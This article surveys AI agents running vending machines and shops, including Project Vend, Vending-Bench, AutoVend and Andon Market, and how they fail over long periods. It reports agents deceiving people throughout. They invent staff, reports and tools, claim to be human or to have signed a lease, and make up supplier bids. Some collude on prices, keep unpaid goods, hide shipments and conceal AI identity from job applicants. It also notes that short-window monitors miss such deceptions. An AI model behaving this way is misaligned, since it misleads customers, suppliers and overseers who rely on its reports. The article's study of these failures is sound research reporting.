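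Haiku's threats to Everett and Sonnet's report to the FBI are good examples of that danger. There is strong evidence that these Claude models become suspicious of others, but not that every agent does. In the excerpts, o3-mini and Gemini got stuck or despaired without accusing anyone.

Anthropic's concern that such behavior could distress customers and coworkers is plausible, since a real supplier would probably find a one-second ultimatum alarming. Vending-Bench cannot test this, because Everett was a simulated correspondent and no human received the threats.

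Anthropic also worried that similar agents might fail for similar reasons, and that the effects could spread through the economy. Backlund and Petersson found that models from three companies made the same mistake about deliveries. This is evidence of a shared weakness, although the simulation's timing made the mistake more likely. Each agent ran its shop alone, so the experiment could not show whether one agent's failure would trigger another's.

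## Have newer models and better tools ended such failures?

Nobody has reported another shop-running agent that invented a colleague, quarrelled over her and then insisted that it was a person, as Claudius did. Agents built on newer models also run shops much better. But some have made up staff, tools and documents when people asked about them, and in 2026 one told journalists that it had signed a lease.

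### Project Vend's second phase

After the first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and rebuilt much of the scaffolding. In its December 2025 report, Anthropic describes software to track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, and an inventory system that always showed what Claudius had paid for an item. Claudius could also set itself reminders and use a web browser to check prices.

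In the second phase, Claudius's instructions required it to follow procedures. It had tended in the first phase to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Now it had to check both with its research tools before answering. Prices and waits increased but became more realistic, and Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the second phase went on.

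These tools can help an agent stay coherent by giving it something to consult besides its own earlier messages. If Claudius had checked a list of supplier contacts, it might have seen that no one named Sarah worked at Andon Labs. But an agent can ignore a record or add a false entry to it, as Claudius did when it recorded an April Fools' meeting that never happened.

Anthropic describes no new claim to be human in the second phase. The reason is hard to identify because the company changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and kept changing the setup throughout. Such episodes may have been rare even with the old model, since the first phase produced only one known episode in about a month.

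Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. Staff sometimes woke to find the two had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Cash declared "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" after 12 hours and 47 minutes and boasted of an "infinite pipeline" across four continents, though the shops were in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius questioned none of this and repeated it with added praise.

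Anthropic likens these nights to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" described in its safety report on the Claude 4 models, a tendency for the models to slide into spiritual talk in long conversations with each other. More forceful instructions eventually dealt with the problem. Claudius and Cash had only each other's messages to go on, whereas on 31 March Axel Backlund told Claudius that the phone call never happened.

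Claudius also got confused during a staff vote on its boss's name. An employee convinced it, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company supported "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague called Mihir. The employee then proposed changing this to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in to give Cash the job. This was much milder than inventing Sarah, because Mihir and the vote were real and an employee had encouraged the mistake.

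Cash was a weak check on such errors because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, Anthropic found, shared many of its blind spots. If each agent accepts one false claim in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will accept about one false claim in a hundred. If they always accept the same false claims, both will accept one in ten, and the second agent adds no protection. Claudius also reported to Cash in writing, so Cash could base a decision on a mistake in Claudius's report.

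The results fit this explanation. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were also ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic had more success with a third agent, Clothius, whose job of designing merchandise was clearly separate.

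People could also fool the agents with false information. In The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), Joanna Stern describes how a fellow reporter forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's powers. Claudius at first called the minutes fabricated, but after the two agents discussed them, Cash accepted them and everything in the machine became free.

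### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether agents can stay coherent over much longer runs than those in the original simulation. Each agent gets $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agent has better note-taking and reminder tools than its predecessors had.

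In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,181.87. Andon found that the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year. In the first Vending-Bench, a delivery that had not yet arrived often triggered a breakdown. The new test makes some deliveries late on purpose, so finishing the year without a decline is an improvement.

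A newer model can earn less than an older one. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, second only to Astra, and Grok 4.7 made $10,537.

Astra's score is about seven times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average in the first version, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The second version runs for longer and counts only money in the bank, not unsold stock. It also has harsher suppliers, better tools and clearer instructions about what to maximize. Comparing scores within the second version is a better guide to progress.

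Even there, a short breakdown may not show in the bank balance. Astra's profit averages about $41 a day, so if it spent two days telling suppliers it was human and earned nothing, it would lose about $82, far less than the $1,074 margin that Andon prints beside its score. The machine might also keep selling snacks during the episode, and Claudius's own two-day episode caused no recorded loss. Somebody would have to search the messages to find such an episode, and a single run produces 60 to 100 million tokens.

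### Mistakes that come back

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) looked more closely at how agents change over time. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan and ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, supplying them from one warehouse and paying for every restocking visit. The researchers ran five models three times each and compared them with a conventional program that followed fixed stock-control rules.

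The program ended with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 309,000, but the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. In 13 of the 15 runs, the agent's assets grew more slowly on days 136–165 than on days 16–45. This does not prove that the agents were getting worse, because outside conditions and the stock they held had also changed. The study didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Opus model, which lead Andon's test.

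In one of the study's examples, an agent fixed an error without learning from it. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests for four units each of a product when the warehouse had only three left. The simulator rejected the requests, and the agent sent the three units to one site. On day 168, it made the same four impossible requests and fixed them the same way. It had a notebook that lasted the whole run, so it could have written the lesson down.

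None of the failures Shi and colleagues describe involves an invented person or a claim to have a body. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each problem is. The cases do suggest that many agents still fail to keep a business going for months, and that they fail for ordinary reasons.

Newer models have trouble with office work too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee.

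### A forgotten handbook

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco, with an agent called Luna as its manager. Luna had $100,000 to spend and hired human staff, though Andon is their legal employer. It also wrote an employee handbook, which, according to TechFeed, called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and dismissal if the lateness continued.

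One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no contractual action. Andon eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon reviewed the decision and carried it out.

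*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Andon's explanation that the handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory". A reminder was enough to get Luna to use the rules again, so it had probably stopped consulting the handbook rather than lost it. Andon regards this as typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting on their own initiative.

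Unlike Claudius, which recalled a meeting that never took place, Luna forgot a sensible procedure it had written. Nothing made Luna consult it when the worker was late. This shows why compulsory checks helped in Project Vend, where Anthropic made Claudius look up prices before answering.

It is unclear whether the model responsible was Claude Sonnet 4.6, as Stan says, or Claude Opus 4.8, as TechFeed says. Both are much newer than Sonnet 3.7, the model that ran the original Claudius.

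Mona, the agent at Andon's café in Stockholm, made a different kind of mistake. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff pointed out that they would probably explode (Willison, 2026). Mona showed bad judgement about a real kitchen, but nobody reports that it claimed to have cooked anything.

### Invented staff and a signed lease

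The closest parallels to Sarah come from Andon's other vending machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven of them, in the offices of several companies. At one, Andon's Lukas Petersson asked who made sure that prices were fair. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, described a pricing team of four. When Petersson asked for their names, the model noted in its written reasoning that it had no actual names, then made up four, including "Priya Patel" for the procurement specialist.

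The same model made up a safety inspection report when Petersson asked for one. It gave him a link and mentioned minor wear on the cabinet hinges. It also told him it had e-mailed him a copy, although it had noted in its reasoning that it could not send e-mail.

An agent running on GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, falsely told Backlund that it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts. When he doubted this, it gave the tool's name and listed its inputs. After he threatened to replace it or shut it down, it promised to stop using the tool "to avoid confusion", without admitting that the tool did not exist. Claudius's prank story had similarly let it change course without retracting anything it had said.

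Andon found that nearly all such fabrications were attempts to please a customer. That may explain the pricing team, since Petersson had asked for names. It does not explain Sarah very well, because the people who heard about her were displeased and nobody is known to have asked Claudius for a contact at Andon.

Claudius has also made further claims that imply it has a body. During the newsroom test, The Wall Street Journal found an employee searching beside the machine for cash that Claudius said it had left there for her. Claudius was still running on Sonnet 3.7 at that point, so the incident is not evidence about newer models.

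Luna's claims are better evidence. According to a summary in Claw Times, Luna told NBC News (2026) that it handled the whole business, including "signing the lease", but a human had to sign the lease in front of a notary. Luna also offered to "come by the studio" in an e-mail to an art vendor, which is the closest parallel in the 2026 accounts to Claudius's promise to deliver goods in person. But the phrase is common in business e-mails, and there is no report that Luna defended it when challenged.

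Luna made another false claim, that the shop sold tea. Minutes later, it e-mailed NBC a correction and wrote, "I struggle with fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna used a Google Gemini model for speech and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for text. If Luna made the claim aloud, as seems likely, Google's model made the mistake and Anthropic's wrote the correction, so the e-mail shows less self-knowledge than it seems to.

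There may have been other cases that nobody noticed. In 2025, Andon used AI models to monitor its agents for misbehavior as they worked, but each check covered only a short stretch of messages, which was often too little to establish whether an agent's statement was true. To compensate, Andon added periodic reviews of longer stretches. The lack of a second blazer episode in the published accounts is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a systematic search would provide.

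### Deception without confusion

When hiring staff, Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Its reason, quoted by RetailWire, was that disclosing this would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Luna could correctly say that it was an AI but chose not to volunteer it, whereas Claudius claimed to be human.

Andon found more serious dishonesty when it tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model set what was then a record in the vending simulation while making up supplier bids. It also colluded with competitors and broke truces with them. At one point it recognized that price fixing might be illegal, but it later proposed similar deals.

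An agent can gain from making up a bid, because a supplier who believes it may lower the price, but Claudius gained nothing by inventing Sarah. An agent that lies about a bid can also still use the real prices in its own plans, while a confused agent acts on the falsehood, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it demanded compensation for goods it had already received.

Andon says that deception can be hard to tell from hallucination or forgetfulness. The gpt-oss-20b agent reasoned that it lacked real names, which points to deception, but it also described the invented names to itself as placeholders. For Claudius, there is no published reasoning to examine.

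In Andon Labs' September tests, none of the three new models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. To do these things for long, an agent has to keep track of what it has received, paid and promised, so they are signs of better long-horizon coherence. They can also raise an agent's score, so a higher bank balance is some evidence that the agent kept accurate track of its business, but not that it was honest with others.

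More capable models can still be confused about what is real. In a 2026 security test, Claude Mythos 5 "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation" when its environment was real, according to an Anthropic statement that US congressman Casar (2026) quoted in a letter to the company.
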